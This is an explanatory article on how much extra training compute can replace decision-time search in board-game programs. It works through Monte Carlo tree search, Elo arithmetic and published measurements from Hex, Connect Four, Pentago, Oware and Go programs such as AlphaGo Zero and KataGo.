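# How much training compute replaces search at decision time in board games

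## The two ways to buy playing strength, and how to compare them

Many programs for board games such as chess and Go contain a neural network, which developers train on a very large number of games. Training compute is the total arithmetic, in floating-point operations (FLOP), used to produce the network, including the arithmetic used to generate the games it learns from. Decision-time search is the computation a trained program can do during a game to explore possible continuations before it chooses a move. More of either makes the program stronger, and within limits, more of one can make up for less of the other.

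### The network and its search

Most measurements of this trade-off concern programs built like AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its network as a function that takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move, along with a value that estimates the outcome on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). A program can play from the probabilities alone, without search, by evaluating the current position once and choosing the most probable move. Such a program is called the raw network.

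The search that AlphaZero adds is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of continuations one position at a time. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out the procedure for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero descends. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At every position on the way it takes the move with the highest sum Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves that have a high probability from the network and few visits so far:

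U = c × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the network's probability for the move, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, set c to 1.5 when training a chess player on a single machine with eight graphics processors. With that constant, here is an invented position with three legal moves after 16 simulations:

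| Move | P | Visits | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The next simulation goes to B, although the network gave A twice the probability. The program applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, and then to each later move, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds it to the tree. Suppose its value is +0.5 for the player choosing between A, B and C. The program passes this value back up the path, and B's average rises from 0.20 to (5 × 0.20 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.25. B's bonus shrinks to 0.27 because B now has six visits, but its sum of 0.52 is still higher than A's 0.44, so the following simulation also goes to B. If the value had been −0.4 instead, B's average would have fallen to 0.10 and its sum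 to 0.37, and the following simulation would have gone to A. When the budget of simulations runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

The search can correct the network's first answer. In Braun's example, the network may give a high rating to a move that wins a pawn, but the search may find a dangerous reply and shift its visits to a safer move. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) note in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that the search improves on the network by concentrating visits on the moves with the highest Q, and that this improvement depends on sufficiently accurate value estimates. Individual estimates can be far off, but their errors tend to cancel because Q averages over many positions. Silver and colleagues give this as their reason for pairing a neural network with this kind of search.

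### Training the network to imitate its own search

Training starts from random weights. The program plays both sides of each game and runs a search before every move, with 800 simulations in AlphaZero and 1,600 in AlphaGo Zero. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received and, once the game is over, the result. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network to reduce this error:

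error = (result − value)² − Σ (visit share × log of the network's probability)

(The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights.) The squared term pulls the value towards the result of the game. The sum over the moves is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares, so it pulls those probabilities towards the search's result. If the search in the three-move position ends with 25 visits to A, 70 to B and 5 to C, training moves the network's probabilities from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 towards 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. After enough of this training, the raw network plays B with no search. The search can then start from the better probabilities and improve on them, and the cycle repeats. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the search as an expert and the network as an apprentice that imitates it.

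This loop is why one resource can replace the other. A well-trained network immediately gives an answer that a less trained network reaches only after many simulations.

It also means that most of the training compute is itself search. AlphaZero's developers used 5,000 of Google's TPU processors to generate games and 64, of a newer generation, to adjust the network. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, count about 2,000 network evaluations in self-play for each training update computed through the network, and they leave the updates out of the bill altogether. Their formula for training compute is

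C = S × T × F × D

where S is the number of optimisation steps, D the number of new positions needed to trigger each step, T the number of simulations per move and F the cost of one network evaluation. S × D is the number of positions in the self-play games, multiplying by T gives the number of evaluations, and multiplying by F turns evaluations into arithmetic. A tenfold increase in training compute can therefore mean ten times as many games, ten times as much search in each game, a network ten times as costly to run, or some mixture. These need not add the same strength, so a figure for "ten times the training" always carries a recipe with it.

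### Elo, and why a straight line means a power law

Strength needs a scale. The usual one is Elo, on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. If player i has rating r(i) and player j has rating r(j), the expected score of i, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r(j) − r(i)) / 400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points 76%, and 400 points 91%, which is odds of ten to one. (The AlphaGo Zero paper prints the formula with the exponential function in place of powers of ten. That version would turn a 200-point lead into 62%, while the paper's own gloss on 200 points is 75%, so the base-ten formula is the one to use.)

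Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. Even a 100-point gain in one study may not equal a 100-point gain in another, because the scale can stretch or shrink. Ratings computed only from games between versions of one program come out unrealistically high, so Silver and colleagues included match results against human professionals. In chess, the many draws between strong players compress the scale.

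Studies of compute and strength tend to find that Elo rises by a fixed number of points each time compute goes up tenfold. Neumann and Gros show what this means in terms of playing strength. Give each player a strength γ such that i's expected score against j is γ(i) / (γ(i) + γ(j)). A player with twice the opponent's strength then scores two thirds. Matching this with the Elo formula gives

rating = 400 × log₁₀(γ), or γ = 10^(rating / 400)

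Now let the rating be c × log₁₀(X) plus a constant, where X is compute. Then γ is proportional to 10^((c / 400) × log₁₀(X)), which is X^(c / 400). A straight line on a graph of Elo against the logarithm of compute therefore means that strength is a power law in compute, with an exponent equal to the slope divided by 400. At 400 Elo per tenfold step, the exponent is 1, so doubling the compute doubles the strength. At 200 Elo per step, the exponent is one half, so doubling the strength takes four times the compute.

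No such line can continue forever. A player that never turns a won position into a drawn or lost one, or a drawn position into a lost one, plays perfectly, and neither more training nor more search can make it stronger.

### The exchange rate

Put both resources into one formula, with a points of Elo for each tenfold step of training compute and b points for each tenfold step of search:

Elo = a × log₁₀(training) + b × log₁₀(search) + constant

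A tenfold increase in training raises the player's rating by a points, and a tenfold cut in search lowers it by b points. To keep the rating constant, these changes must cancel, so one tenfold step of training replaces a/b tenfold steps of search. This ratio is the exchange rate. On a graph of search against training with logarithmic axes, the combinations that give the same Elo form an equal-strength curve. Under this formula the curve is a straight line, and the exchange rate is its slope without the minus sign.

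As an invented example, let a be 600 and b be 400, so that the rate is 1.5. A program with 10^15 FLOP of training that searches 1,000 nodes per move then has the same rating as these others:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Nodes per move |
|---|---|
| 10^14 | about 32,000 |
| 10^15 | 1,000 |
| 10^16 | about 32 |
| 10^17 | 1 |

Each row has ten times the training of the row above and 10^1.5, or about 32, times less search.

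The exchange rate is a ratio of two Elo slopes, so multiplying all Elo differences by the same factor doesn't change it. This makes exchange rates easier to compare across studies than Elo gains. However, compression only near the top of the scale, such as draws cause in chess, can still distort the rate.

Some authors state the inverse of this ratio. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which is about AI in general, says that ten times more inference compute is often worth between half an order of magnitude and one order of magnitude more pre-training compute. Inverted, that is an exchange rate between 1 and 2.

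### A little less search, or none

The exchange rate measures how much extra training makes up for a small cut in search from the present budget. Replacing all search takes the sum of the extra training for each small cut along the way, and multiplying out this marginal rate gives that total only if the equal-strength curve is straight the whole way. The curve in the invented example is straight by construction, so cutting search from 1,000 nodes to one, which is three tenfold steps, requires 3 / 1.5 = 2 tenfold steps of training, a factor of 100.

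Real curves bend, so a slope measured on one part can mislead about the rest. Braun's chess player was rated 1,658 as a raw network and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, a difference of 1,593 points. The last tenfold step, from 10,000 searches to 100,000, added only 137 of them. Assuming that the other four steps added the same amount would give a total of 5 × 137 = 685 points, less than half of the true figure. The error grows when Elo is converted to training compute, because the compute needed rises exponentially with the Elo to be replaced. If a tenfold increase in training compute added 500 Elo (again an invented number), replacing 685 points would take 23 times the training compute, and replacing 1,593 points would take about 1,500 times.

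The curve can also end, because the gains from training and from search both flatten out at the extremes. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* therefore fits S-shaped curves rather than straight lines to data from the board game Hex. Search also has a minimum, since a player of this kind has to evaluate at least one position per move. Epoch AI calls the range over which training and search can usefully replace each other the span, and counts a trade as useful while the marginal exchange rate is better than six to one. Outside the span, a trade may take an enormous amount of compute, or no amount of training may be enough.

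People who consider forbidding AI systems to search before they act need to know how much extra training a system would require in total to perform as well without search as it did with it. If the amount is modest, developers can make up for the lost search by spending more on training. But if extra training stops being able to replace search before the system reaches that level, the rule will leave the system permanently less capable.

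### What counts as an amount of search

The word "search" in the formula can stand for three different quantities, and the exchange rate depends on which one it is.

The simplest measure of search effort is nodes per move, which studies also report as simulations, visits or searches. Braun uses it because it does not depend on the hardware; a faster machine does the same search in less time. The count is slightly imprecise, because AlphaGo Zero reuses the part of the tree below the move it has just played, and positions where the game is over need no evaluation by the network. Node counts are of very little use for comparing different kinds of program. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and the conventional engine Stockfish about 70 million, but Stockfish used far less computation to evaluate each one.

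FLOP per move is the number of nodes times the FLOP needed to evaluate each one. Silver and colleagues list the layer dimensions of AlphaGo Zero's two networks, which allows an estimate of FLOP per move for both. Each main layer applies 256 filters of size 3×3 to 256 channels at all 361 points of the board, which takes about 213 million multiplications and as many additions. The smaller network has 38 such layers and needs about 16 billion FLOP per evaluation, while the larger has 78 and needs about 33 billion. Both ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 26 trillion FLOP with the smaller network and 53 trillion with the larger. The larger network therefore used about twice the compute to search the same number of nodes.

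This changes the exchange rate whenever more training compute goes into a bigger network, as it usually should. Suppose the rate is 1.5 in nodes, and ten times the training compute comes with a network that needs 10^0.5 (about three) times as much arithmetic per node. The better-trained player needs 10^1.5 times fewer nodes, but its arithmetic per move falls only by a factor of ten, so the rate in FLOP is 1.0. In general, if the compute per evaluation grows as training compute to the power e, the rate in FLOP is a/b − e. Two studies could measure identical players and publish different rates only because one counts nodes and the other counts FLOP.

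Players that do equal amounts of arithmetic can also take different amounts of time. Braun trained a small chess network to copy one 13 times its size. The two were about level when the small network ran 850 searches to the large one's 64, which equalised the networks' arithmetic. But in the time the large network took to run 64 searches, the small one could run only 186, and with 186 it trailed by 166 Elo. Work on the search tree and the overhead of calling the network used up most of the small network's theoretical advantage.

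The remaining quantity is the FLOP used for search over all the moves the program will ever play. Training happens once but search happens at every move, so an equal-strength curve in FLOP per move is not enough to show which player on it uses the least total compute. Suppose the invented player with 10^15 FLOP of training and 1,000 nodes per move uses a million FLOP per node. Ten times the training takes an extra 9 × 10^15 FLOP and, if the network stays the same size, saves 968 nodes, or nearly 10^9 FLOP, on each move. The extra training therefore reduces total compute only if the program plays more than about nine million moves, as it would on a public server but not in a single match.

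Programs can reach this region quickly in practice. Braun estimates that the whole self-play run took about 100 billion simulations, assuming 500 for each of 209 million positions. At 100,000 simulations per move, the finished player would use the same number in a million moves, or roughly 20,000 games of the average length seen in training. Language models show the same imbalance on a larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 took as much compute as a trillion single uses of it, yet all the uses over a model's lifetime often take far more compute than its training.

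## Measurements on Hex, Connect Four and Pentago

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the exchange rate in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. On a 9×9 board, ten times the training compute replaced about fifteen times the search, down to a single node. That is a rate of 1.2, which Jones fitted to players of every strength. Epoch AI later studied Hex again and found instead that the rate falls as players get stronger, until training can no longer replace search. Neumann and Gros later ran similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago, where ten times the training compute added less than half as many Elo points as in Hex.

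### Two S-curves in place of two straight lines

In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI used Jones's code and data to evaluate Hex players with networks of different sizes and different numbers of nodes per move. Strength followed an S-curve in both resources: extra compute added little at first, then a lot, then little again. Their law adds the two curves together:

Elo = E + S₁(log C) + S₂(log M)

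Here C is training compute, M is the number of nodes per move and E is a constant. They built each S-curve out of two ramps of the form

ramp(x) = d × ln(1 + exp((x − x₀) / d))

A ramp stays close to zero while x is well below x₀, then climbs in a straight line. The constant d sets how gradual the bend is. Subtracting a second ramp that starts at a larger value, x₁, stops the climb there because the two slopes cancel. The S-curve is the difference between the ramps, apart from a scale factor and a constant.

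The exchange rate is now the slope of S₁ divided by the slope of S₂. It is constant only while both resources are on the straight middle stretch of their curves, and the equal-strength curve bends once either resource reaches a flatter part. Suppose three successive tenfold increases in training add 400, 200 and 100 Elo, and going from 1 node to 10, 100 and 1,000 adds the same amounts. Cutting search from 1,000 nodes to 100 loses 100 Elo. A quarter of the first training step makes up for that (if the gain is even within each step), so the rate there is 4. At that rate, 5.6 times the training would replace the whole search. But the next cut loses 200 Elo and the last one 400, while each further training step adds less than the one before. Replacing the whole search therefore takes all three steps, or 1,000 times the training. If training stopped adding Elo after the second step, no amount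 of it would be enough.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) introduced the ramp formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* and also tried it on Jones's data. They took one Hex network, which Jones had trained with 64 nodes per move, and looked at how its strength varied with the number of nodes at test time. A curve fitted to the smaller searches accurately predicted the network's strength with larger ones. Because this network uses about 4.1 million FLOP per node, the curve has the same shape whether the axis shows nodes or FLOP. But a fit to a single network describes only the search half of the trade-off. On a different task, learning to add four-digit numbers, Caballero and colleagues could predict the later results only when their data already included points from beyond the bend. A fit to small searches may therefore miss the point where further search stops helping much.

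### How the rate changes as Hex players improve

Epoch AI found that for weak players, a tenfold increase in training compute replaces slightly more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of search, a factor of about 40. For strong players, a 40-fold increase in training compute (1.6 orders of magnitude) replaces only a factor of 13 in search (1.1 orders of magnitude). That is 0.7 orders of magnitude of search for each order of magnitude of training.

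Jones's rate of 1.2 lies between Epoch AI's rates for weak and strong players. In Epoch AI's fit, cutting search by a factor of 13 takes about 5 times the training for a weak player and 40 times for a strong one, compared with 9 times at Jones's rate. Most of the disagreement probably arises because Jones fitted one slope to curves whose slope changes with strength. The two analyses also compare different sets of players. Jones fitted the rate to the least compute with which any of the networks reached a given Elo, while Epoch AI fitted its law only to networks that followed one scaling policy, a rule for how network size and training grow together. Jones's rate is a reasonable average, but it underestimates the training that strong players need to replace search.

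Epoch AI sets perfect play at 0 Elo, and in its fit, no amount of training gets a player past −500 without more search. The fit adds an S-curve for training to one for search, so training can contribute no more than the full height of its own curve, and search has to supply the rest. A player rated −500 scores about 5% against a perfect opponent. Hex has no draws and the first player can always force a win, so if the two take turns starting, the weaker one wins about a tenth of the games it starts and none of the others.

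A perfect player needs both curves at their maximum, so it cannot trade either training or search for the other, and only one combination of the two reaches perfect play without wasting compute. The span is therefore constant among weak players and shrinks quickly to zero as play nears perfection. Epoch AI expects the span in other tasks to stay roughly constant while systems are far from perfect performance and to shrink in the same way as they approach it.

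A different scaling policy would change the curves' parameters and therefore the figure of −500, and in principle a large enough network could store perfect play for a small board. Adding the curves also assumes that a given number of nodes raises the Elo of a poorly trained network as much as that of a well-trained one. This assumption keeps the law simple, but if it is wrong, the predicted ceiling would shift.

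Under the policy that Epoch AI studied, better-trained networks are also larger. Once a player is down to one node, it cannot search any less, and further training only increases the compute each move takes. At high levels of strength, the equal-strength curve turns upwards at this end. At the other end, a player can add nodes without changing its training compute, and the curve becomes vertical once extra nodes stop helping.

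Developers can also reduce the compute needed per move by training a smaller network for longer. Epoch AI compared this method with searching fewer nodes and found that their combined span was close to the sum of their separate spans. In Hex, a developer can therefore save more compute per move by using both methods than by only searching fewer nodes.

### Less Elo from training in Connect Four and Pentago

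Neumann and Gros chose two games that have strong solvers and are small enough to train many players on. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and try to line up four. In Pentago, they place marbles on a 6×6 board, rotating one quarter of it after each placement, and try to line up five. A player has at most 7 moves to choose from in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago.

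They trained AlphaZero-style players with small, fully connected networks of fixed depth, with layers 4 to 256 neurons wide. Every player ran 300 simulations per move in both training and rated games. Chance affects self-play, so they repeated each training run six times with different random seeds. The ratings came from matches within pools of 1,326 players for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago.

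Neumann and Gros used solvers to identify where perfect play begins. For Connect Four, they used a program that plays perfectly, and excluded players within 10 Elo of it from the fit for network size. For Pentago, they built a nearly perfect opponent by giving their best player ten times the search and using a four-terabyte database to restrict it to optimal moves early in the game. They also recalculated the Connect Four ratings using only games that involved weakened or full-strength versions of the solver. The effect of network size was almost the same, so it does not depend on the players having learned from similar games.

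They report their results as power-law exponents, which give the Elo gained per tenfold step when multiplied by 400:

| Resource | Game | Exponent | Elo per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size, with ample training | Connect Four | 0.88 | 352 |
| Network size, with ample training | Pentago | 0.87 | 348 |
| Training compute, with the best network size | Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 |
| Training compute, with the best network size | Pentago | 0.55 | 220 |

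The compute exponents describe the best player found at each level of compute. Averaging over the six seeds changed them only slightly, so lucky runs do not explain them.

Neumann and Gros calculated a compute exponent of roughly 1.3 for Hex from Jones's data, or 520 Elo per tenfold increase in training compute. A player with ten times its opponent's training compute would score about 95% in Hex and 78% in Connect Four or Pentago. Doubling a player's strength takes 1.7 times the compute in Hex and 3.5 times in the other two games. Neumann and Gros could not explain the gap, but they suggest that it may come from the games themselves or from the networks, since Jones increased network depth and width together.

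The exchange rate depends on how much Elo both training and search add, so a smaller gain from training does not necessarily mean a lower rate. The main experiments could not measure the gain from search because every player used 300 simulations. If search, like training, adds less than half as much Elo in Connect Four as in Hex, the two games could have the same rate.

The two exponents do show how the cost of a move should grow with training. Strength rises as network size to the power 0.88 when training is ample, and as compute to the power 0.55 when the network has the best size for its budget. Setting the two equal gives

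best network size ∝ C^(0.55 / 0.88) = C^0.62

and the sizes of the best players fit this line well. Ten times the training compute therefore calls for a network about four times as large. In a fully connected network, the arithmetic per evaluation grows roughly in proportion to size, so an exchange rate measured in FLOP would be about 0.62 lower than the same rate measured in nodes.

By the same formula, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to a hundred times too small for the compute DeepMind used to train them. Neumann and Gros warn that the formula may not carry over to larger games and other kinds of network. They also point out that there is good reason to prefer a small network, because the program can then search more positions in the same time.

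### Dividing a move's budget between network and search

To test the limits of that advantage, Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four players the same amount of compute per move. A network that needed ten times as much compute per simulation got a tenth of the simulations, so the smallest networks could search up to a hundred times as many positions as the largest.

At every budget, Elo still rose with network size among the smaller networks. This trend held only up to a certain size, which was larger when the budget allowed more arithmetic per move. At the largest budgets, Elo followed a power law in network size for all but the largest networks, with an exponent much smaller than the 0.88 found when every player had 300 simulations.

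A little algebra shows what the players were trading. Let a tenfold increase in network size add s Elo and a tenfold increase in nodes add b:

Elo = s × log₁₀(size) + b × log₁₀(nodes) + constant

If the arithmetic per node is proportional to size, a fixed budget B means that nodes = B / size, in suitable units. Substituting this gives

Elo = (s − b) × log₁₀(size) + b × log₁₀(B) + constant

A larger network is a better use of the budget when s exceeds b. With 300 simulations, s was about 350, so a tenfold step of search probably added less than about 350 Elo on the rising stretch. Since ten times the training compute added 220, the exchange rate in nodes would be at least 220 / 350, or about 0.6. This lower bound is rough because the 220 comes from players with the best network size for their training compute, whereas the fixed-budget test used networks trained for as long as was useful.

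Where the trend breaks, s is no longer greater than b. Large networks might stop gaining because they are close to perfect play or because they have too few nodes to search. If perfect play were the only cause, a bigger budget should move the break to a smaller network or leave it in place. The break moved to a larger network, so a shortage of nodes is the more likely cause in most of the test. The best split therefore divides the budget between network size and search, and a bigger budget favours a larger network.

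Neumann and Gros left out players with fewer than two simulations per move, so they did not test play without search, where the whole budget would go into a single evaluation. They did check the networks' predictions without search, on positions from random Connect Four games that the solver had evaluated. The error in the predicted results changed little with network size. The move probabilities improved with size but stayed far from the solver's choices, and the smallest networks did worse than a uniform guess over the legal moves. Yet the largest of these networks, with 300 simulations, was within 10 Elo of perfect play. Search was probably correcting many of their errors, although the networks may be more accurate in real games, because random games contain many positions that good players never reach.

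### Games in which larger networks play worse

In Oware, a game in which players sow seeds around a board and capture them, a power law did not hold throughout. Neumann and Gros measured a compute exponent of 0.37, or about 150 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, but the largest networks played worse than the medium-sized ones. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), they found the same reversal in Checkers and looked for the cause in how often different positions occur.

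Under Zipf's law, first known from language, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. Board positions follow a similar law, with exponents of roughly 0.8 to 1 for Connect Four and Pentago, because the game branches. If every position offers b moves, there are b^t possible positions after t moves, and each is correspondingly rare. The most frequent positions in Connect Four therefore come from the opening.

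The networks learned these frequent positions best, even though a conventional solver needed far longer for the most frequent positions than for the rare ones. They were least accurate in positions that a search could settle quickly. This may be one reason why combining training and search works so well, and why replacing either one entirely with the other takes so much compute.

Oware and Checkers differ in structure because both remove pieces from the board, so many different games end in the same few positions. For example, there are only 992 ways to place two kings on a Checkers board. These endings are among the most frequent positions in training. In Oware, the roughly 160 most common positions are mostly openings, but more than 80% of the less common ones come from late in the game.

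Neumann and Gros found that larger Oware networks predicted the results of late positions better than smaller ones did, but those of early positions worse. A small network has room for little more than the openings, while a larger one can also learn the endings. In the largest network, the error on early positions fell, levelled off and then rose towards the end of training, while the error on late positions kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest that this happens because the correct answers for the openings keep changing as the player improves, whereas the result of a nearly finished game stays the same. Each change can make the network forget part of what it had learned about the opening, and a large network can get stuck in a state that fits the many endings well.

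The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive. Oware players trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so the reversal is not caused by reaching perfect play. But leaving late positions out of the training data does not remove the reversal, and the frequency pattern is harder to see in Checkers. Neumann and Gros suggest that positions may be too crude a stand-in for the skills the networks learn.

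Where larger networks play worse, using extra training compute on a larger network increases the search needed to keep the same Elo, instead of reducing it. The large Oware networks also used much of their capacity on endings, where positions have few continuations and even an unguided search can find the best move with little compute. All the players in these tests had 300 simulations per move. Knowledge of the endings would help a network more if it played without search, so the decline might be smaller there, but no one has tested this.

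### A later test of the training curve

The closest later work does not use search. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained networks on two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. To get Elo ratings, they ran each pair of players separately on the same levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Increasing training compute tenfold added 241 Elo in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. These gains are close to the 220 for Connect Four and Pentago, but the scales are so different that the match may be a coincidence.

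Their best network size grew more slowly with training compute than in the board games. With ten times the training compute, the best network used about 2.7 times as much arithmetic per evaluation, compared with about four times in Connect Four and Pentago. If that slower growth also held for a player that searches, extra training would add less to the compute needed for each node.

Zheng and colleagues criticise Jones, and also Neumann and Gros, for fitting laws without checking their predictions on larger training runs. Their own laws passed such checks at ten times the compute used for fitting, and a larger Craftax run reached about the strength they had predicted. However, at the low end of the Craftax range, the best network size did not grow steadily with compute, though the overall trend looked smooth. They conclude there is no reason to expect a scaling law in every environment.

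## Go: a gap of 2,000 Elo between the raw network and the searching player

The best-known measurement of what search adds to a trained network comes from Go, in which two players place stones on a 19×19 grid to surround territory. In 2017, DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero with and without search and found a difference of 2,130 Elo. Later tests of two open-source programs, ELF OpenGo and KataGo, show how the gain from search increases with the amount of search. KataGo's training records also show how much extra training adds, so we can estimate a rough exchange rate between training and search, which is close to the rates found in Hex.

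### One network, with and without search

DeepMind trained the larger of its two AlphaGo Zero networks for 40 days, on 29 million games of self-play, and then entered it in a tournament against earlier versions of AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues allowed every program five seconds per move:

| Player | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | One machine with 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | One machine with 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
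| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| Raw network of AlphaGo Zero | One evaluation per move | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

The paper doesn't report the number of simulations used in the tournament, but it can be estimated from self-play, where 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds with the smaller network. At that speed, 20,000 simulations fit in five seconds. The larger network needs twice the arithmetic per evaluation, so the number may have been closer to 10,000. Going from one evaluation to 10,000 or 20,000 is roughly four tenfold increases, so the 2,000 Elo gap averages about 500 Elo per tenfold increase, or roughly 150 per doubling.

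A gap of 2,130 points corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to one, too lopsided for a direct match to measure, so the rating program inferred it from a chain of closer pairings. The 327-point gap at the top of the chain, between AlphaGo Zero and Master, looks sound. It predicts a score of 87% for AlphaGo Zero, which won 89 of 100 games against Master in a separate match with two hours per player. The gap between Lee and Master is the least certain. At 1,119 points apart, Lee should win about one game in 630, and if it won twice as often, the gap would shrink by 120 points. The gap between the raw network and the full program is therefore less precise than a four-digit figure implies. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) rounds it to 2,000.

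This comparison measures how much search adds in total to one particular network. It doesn't show how much more training the raw network would need to reach 5,185, which would require ratings for raw networks at several stages of training. DeepMind published a learning curve for the whole 40 days, but every player on it searched for 0.4 seconds per move. The paper also reports how often its networks predicted the moves of human professionals, but this can't replace a rating, because a network trained on human games predicted more of those moves than either AlphaGo Zero network, yet the self-taught program was beating it within a day of starting to train.

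One pair in the table is close to equal strength. The raw network was 89 Elo behind AlphaGo Fan, for an expected score of 37% in a match, even though Fan searched with 176 GPUs. Two years of progress had replaced nearly all of that search, but more training was only part of this progress. Silver and colleagues separately trained different network designs on the same set of games. Switching to a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo, and merging the older programs' two networks into one added around 600 more.

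### What doubling the search still adds

Facebook's ELF OpenGo reimplements AlphaZero for Go. An early version, searching about 80,000 positions per move, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) then tested whether a stronger final version could still gain from more search. They played it against itself, giving one side twice as many rollouts (their word for simulations) as the other, at several search sizes between 800 and 25,600 rollouts.

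The side with more search won 80–90% of its games as White, but only 55–75% as Black. The benefit to Black of doubling its search shrank towards zero as the searches grew. Tian and colleagues conclude that the network has a skill ceiling as Black, and suggest that komi, the 7.5 points White receives for moving second, makes a considerable difference.

The two effects can be separated with a little algebra. Let doubling add d Elo, and let playing White be worth w. The side with more search then leads by d + w as White and by d − w as Black. With the smaller searches, scores of about 85% and 75% give

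d + w = 301 and d − w = 191, so d ≈ 246 and w ≈ 55

With the largest, scores of about 85% and 50% give

d + w = 301 and d − w = 0, so d ≈ w ≈ 150

On this reading, the gain from doubling the search falls for both colours, from about 250 Elo to 150, so Black has no limit of its own. White's head start grows because stronger players make better use of the bonus points. These figures are approximate because the scores are, but they agree with the overall gain of about 200 Elo that Tian and colleagues report.

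A network playing against itself may exaggerate the gain, because the side with more search covers every continuation its opponent has searched. Tian and colleagues therefore also tested the final version against the early version, which has a different network, and again found about 200 Elo per doubling. That is about 660 Elo per tenfold step, somewhat more than AlphaGo Zero's average.

Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that the network's capacity limits the program's strength, because search keeps finding moves that a network of this size cannot learn to choose without it. The gain from doubling the search does not prove this by itself, since search can help any imperfect player, whatever causes its weaknesses. But training the same network for 2 million optimisation steps instead of 1.5 million hardly helped, which also suggests a capacity limit. Another possible reason, they say,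 is that the self-play games had become too similar for the network to learn much from them.

ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders, which human beginners learn after a few examples. A ladder is a forced sequence in which one player chases a group of stones, often across the whole board, and a single distant stone decides whether the chase succeeds. A search can play out the chase move by move, while a raw network has to judge the outcome in one pass. Tian and colleagues suspect that ELF OpenGo's type of network is poorly suited to ladders and has to memorise individual cases. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 rollouts generally reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them.

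### KataGo from one visit to 4,096

KataGo is an open-source program that David Wu began in 2019 and volunteers now train with their own hardware. Its strength at different numbers of visits is known largely because of research into how to defeat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) needed to establish how strong KataGo was before attacking it, and measured a 40-block network from 2022 with and without search. (A block is a pair of layers.) *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) later rated the same network at 4,096 visits. The ratings are on the scale of goratings.org, a ranking of professional players:

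| Visits per move | Elo | Gain over no search | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,738 | – | – |
| 8 | 3,063 | 325 | 108 |
| 512 | 4,500 | 1,762 | 240 |
| 4,096 | 5,124 | 2,386 | 208 |

The total is close to AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 points, though it comes from a different program and a smaller search. The first few visits add the least per doubling, probably because a search of eight positions covers little beyond the moves the network ranks highest. Cutting KataGo's search from 4,096 visits to eight would remove most of its benefit.

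The 2,738 rating, the level of a weak professional, rests on a long chain of estimates. The chain starts from the assumption that ELF OpenGo with 80,000 rollouts would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, and works down through an older KataGo network. An independent check gave a similar result, with a slightly weaker network ranking about level with the top 100 players in Europe when it played without search on an online Go server. An error in the starting assumption would shift every rating in the table equally, so the gains would not change.

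*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* also compared several KataGo networks across a range of visits. Their Elo curves were roughly straight on a logarithmic scale of visits and had similar shapes, with the stronger networks higher up. More search therefore added about as much Elo to a weak network as to a strong one. Epoch AI assumed this for Hex when it added one curve for training to another for search, and the assumption appears to hold in Go as well.

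Search also strengthens networks trained differently from AlphaZero's. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested KLENT on a 9×9 Go board. This method trains a network to estimate the value of each possible move rather than of the position as a whole. Adding a standard tree search after training made the KLENT players stronger, and their strength rose with the number of simulations.

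Two players of about equal strength in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* show most clearly how much search a better network can replace. One used a KataGo network from December 2023 with extra training against known attacks, and reached 3,951 Elo with 64 visits. The other used a vision transformer, a type of network developed for images, and needed 65,536 visits, about a thousand times as many, to reach 3,974. The networks differ in design as well as training, so this comparison does not show how much training compute replaces a given amount of search.

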